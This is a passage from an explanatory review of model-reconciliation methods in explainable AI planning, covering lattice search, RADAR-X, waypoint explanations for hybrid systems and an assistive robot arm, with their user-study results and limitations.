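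The answer depends on which simpler model the program uses. If the program left out the lock instead of the step, the landmarks would be picking up the parcel and entering the office. With the lock back in place, the first landmark to fail would be entering the office, which the user already knew was the problem. Sreedharan and colleagues specify only that the program moves one level up the lattice. The program would do better to try each model on that level and choose the most informative landmark.

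The same method can explain why a particular suggestion won't work when the task itself is possible. Suppose the office also has a back door, which the robot can reach by a longer route, and the user asks why the robot doesn't use the front door. The program requires the robot to use the front door in all eight models and again finds the lock and the step. In the researchers' example, a mission controller asks why a rover doesn't collect a rock from one place and soil from another. She may be unaware of four kinds of fact, including what equipment the rover carries. The program selects one of the four, the paths the rover can drive on, and names the place it can't reach.

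### How long the corrections are

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method on 40 impossible problems of eight types. It explained each one within the 100-minute limit, averaging between 8 seconds and 34 minutes depending on the type. They measured the length of an explanation roughly, by counting the places in the planning model where the selected facts appear.

Five of the types consisted of ordinary problems made impossible by forbidding something that every plan needs. For these, the explanations covered between 14 and 48 per cent of what a user would have to read to learn the full model. The other three types came from a competition for programs that detect impossible problems. For two of these, the explanations covered more than 90 per cent of the full model, and for one they averaged 843 corrections, which is more than anyone would read. This is partly because the program selects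 whole kinds of fact, so a user who needs to know about one rough path gets the condition of every path.

The researchers also asked people recruited online which explanations they preferred. In the first study, 39 people read about Alice, who wants Bob to send a package by plane. Every version of Bob's answer included a fact that Alice had overlooked, the shortage of truck fuel. One version added only the landmark, that the package can't get to the airport. Another added the landmark and one failed plan, and the last added three failed plans. About 95 per cent preferred one of the first two versions, and 51 per cent preferred the landmark alone. Random choices would have given the first two 67 per cent, so people disliked the list of three failed plans.

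The second study gave about 60 people a choice between the landmark, one failed plan, and both. Of these people, 75 per cent chose an answer that included the landmark, and 69 per cent chose one that included the failed plan. Sreedharan and colleagues conclude that people prefer explanations with landmarks, but random choices would again have given 67 per cent for the landmark, and with so few people the extra 8 points could easily be due to chance. Neither study tested whether people understood the problem better, and the first couldn't show whether correcting Alice's beliefs helps, because every version corrected them.

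### RADAR-X and the fire chief

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2020), in *RADAR-X*, apply model reconciliation to a program that helps a fire chief make plans. If she doesn't like the suggested plan, she can enter a partial plan, which is a set of actions she wants and, if she likes, their order. The researchers define a minimally contrastive explanation as the smallest set E of corrections to her model for which

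C(π′, M + E) ≥ C* for every plan π′ that she has in mind

Here M is the user's model, M + E is her model after the corrections, and C(π′, M + E) is the cost of her plan in the corrected model, or infinity if the plan doesn't work there. C* is the cost of the best plan in the planner's model. The ≥ allows a tie, so the explanation may show only that her plan is no better than the planner's.

Suppose the robot's route through the back door takes 6 minutes, and the user thinks the front door would take 2. If she learns about the lock, she will expect the robot to fetch the key first, for a total of 7 minutes. Since 7 is more than 6, the lock alone is enough under this definition. But she would believe the front door is slower, when the robot can't use it at all.

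RADAR-X avoids this mistake by computing a stricter version, the smallest set of corrections after which no plan contains the actions she asked for. In this example, the corrections concern the lock and the step. If her idea is possible but has a higher plan cost, the program reports the difference in cost and lets her insist on her idea.

In the researchers' example, the chief wants to send out both small and big fire engines, post on social media and then address the press. The planner's model doesn't allow sending both kinds of engine or holding a press briefing after the post. The explanation contains only one correction, that the post rules out the briefing, because that alone makes her plan impossible. If she drops the briefing, her plan will still fail because it uses both kinds of engine, much as jobs B and C still blocked job A after the manager waived the closing rule.

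RADAR-X can also suggest a revised plan, which partly solves this problem. It can keep as many of her actions as possible. In the example it kept the small engines and the briefing, but these could be the two actions she cares about least. She can instead see both conflicting pairs and choose an action from each, or choose from a list of the largest combinations that fit into a plan. For her four actions, either list took about 30 seconds to compute, and the explanation took 51 seconds. RADAR-X can use a quicker test for impossibility, but the explanation may then not be the smallest.

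Valmeekam and colleagues tested the explanations with 35 students, who chose a delivery plan and then saw the program suggest one that looked impossible given what they knew. Of the 32 who asked for an explanation, 12 asked why the program hadn't suggested their plan, and 20 asked why its plan was better than all others. The second group learned both missing facts at once, and 42 per cent accepted the suggestion. Students who asked about their own plan and then requested a further explanation learned the facts one at a time, and 83 per cent of them accepted it.

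The researchers suggest that people may struggle to take in everything at once. That is plausible, but the students chose which question to ask, so the groups may have differed from the start. The 83 per cent figure also comes from at most 12 people.

### Waypoints and battery charge

Many robots' plans also depend on quantities that change continuously, such as battery charge. Systems that combine such quantities with separate steps are called hybrid systems. In *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems*, Sarwar and Ray (2025) use waypoints, places that every plan must pass through, to explain why a task in such a system is impossible. Their program first ignores the battery and lists every route up to a chosen length. It finds the longest sequence of places that all the routes visit in the same order, then takes the battery into account and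 looks for the first place in the sequence that the robot can't reach.

In Sarwar and Ray's main example, a rover with 10 units of charge has to collect soil and rock from a grid of 25 cells and drive to a base. Every route passes through the same seven cells, and the sixth of these, cell 13, is the first that the rover can't reach. It can't reach cell 13 because the six cells before it, including the starting cell, use 1, 1, 2, 1, 3 and 3 units, a total of 11. The last two use 3 units each because they are on a slope. Sarwar and Ray expect an engineer to work this out from the waypoint. A minimal conflict would be more direct, since it could contain the initial charge and the amounts that the cells use.

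The waypoints also depend on the maximum length of a route. In one warehouse, the program found six waypoints with a limit of 12 moves but only four with a limit of 17, because longer routes could avoid the other two. In two of the six types of problem tested, the routes had nothing in common except the start and the destination, so the program could explain only that the system couldn't reach its destination. The program produced every explanation in less than half a minute.

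Waypoints don't require a model of the user, but they also don't correct her beliefs. Sarwar (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, describes another method that does. It goes through the routes that the user might expect a warehouse robot to take:

1. If a route uses a connection that exists only in the user's model, the program removes that connection from her model.
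2. If the route would fail even in the user's own model, for example because the battery would run out, it needs no explanation.
3. Otherwise, the program writes the limits on movement and battery charge as a linear program and finds a minimal conflict, which shows which stretch of the route is to blame.

In Sarwar's example, the user doesn't know about an obstacle in one cell, or that spilled oil doubles the robot's battery use in others. After the program tells her about the obstacle, she expects a different route that goes through the oil, where the battery would run out before the robot reached the charging station. The minimal conflict contains the higher rate of battery use, but the explanation lists only cells. The method doesn't yet correct the user's beliefs about battery use, so it has to deal with such routes one stretch at a time.

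For one warehouse problem with up to 15 moves, the user's map contained 98,862 routes. The program took 3.6 hours to produce three corrections to the map and 41,513 blocked stretches. One sentence about the oil could probably have replaced most of this output. The method is more practical for questions about a single route, which it answered in about 0.2 seconds on average.

### What does the user believe?

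A program needs information about a user's model to correct it, and this is the weak point of the approach. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), the original work on model reconciliation assumed that the planner had access to the user's model. RADAR-X relies on the same assumption. In practice, hardly any organisation has a formal description of what each employee believes about its robots or schedules.

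The lattice is one answer to this objection, because it requires only a list of facts the user might be missing. But it assumes her model is a simplified version of the true one. Suppose she wrongly believes there is a spare key in the kitchen. She can accept all the facts about the lock and the step and still expect a plan. To correct her, the program would have to include key locations in its list, and a designer can't foresee every false belief.

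Other researchers try to learn about the user. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) replaces her model with one learned in advance that predicts how explanations will affect her. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) lets the planner be uncertain about her beliefs by giving them probabilities. In *On Model Reconciliation* (2022), the robot knows nothing about her model at first. It proposes explanations, and she evaluates each one until they find one that works. This assumes that they use the same terms, understand each other perfectly and tell the truth.

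When a program has to guess what the user knows, it is usually safer to underestimate. A user who reads about a lock she already knew about loses a few seconds, but if the program wrongly assumes that she knows about it, the explanation fails. A planner can even treat her model as empty, an option Valmeekam and colleagues mention, but the explanations may become long.

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheelchair-mounted robot arm for people with severe motor impairments. The system uses the user's question to infer where the user and the robot disagree. If someone asks why the robot can't grasp the greenish cup, a language model compares the question with the objects and actions the robot knows. The robot may never have learned about such an object, may not see one now, may be unable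 to perform the action, or may have to do something else first. The user may also be wrong that there is a problem.

Besch and colleagues tested a small open-weight language model on 40 situations, three times each. Its explanations were always correct when the question was whether the robot had located an object. For actions that were waiting on something else, they were correct 79 per cent of the time, and 92 per cent after the researchers added a glossary of unusual names. The robot's software listed a kitchen cabinet under its IKEA product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the model sometimes misread as a bag. The researchers haven't yet tested the explanations with users.

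These explanations also prove less than those from the lattice, because the program checks one action at a time and stops at the first mismatch. For example, a closed door explains why the robot can't put a cup in the microwave now, but the robot might be able to open the door first.

The method's main advantage is that the user can correct the robot. The other methods assume the planner's model is correct, but a robot with a camera can easily be mistaken. If the robot says the microwave is closed, the user can reply that it is open, and the program changes the robot's model to match. The program doesn't check the user's correction, so if she is wrong, the robot will act on her mistake.
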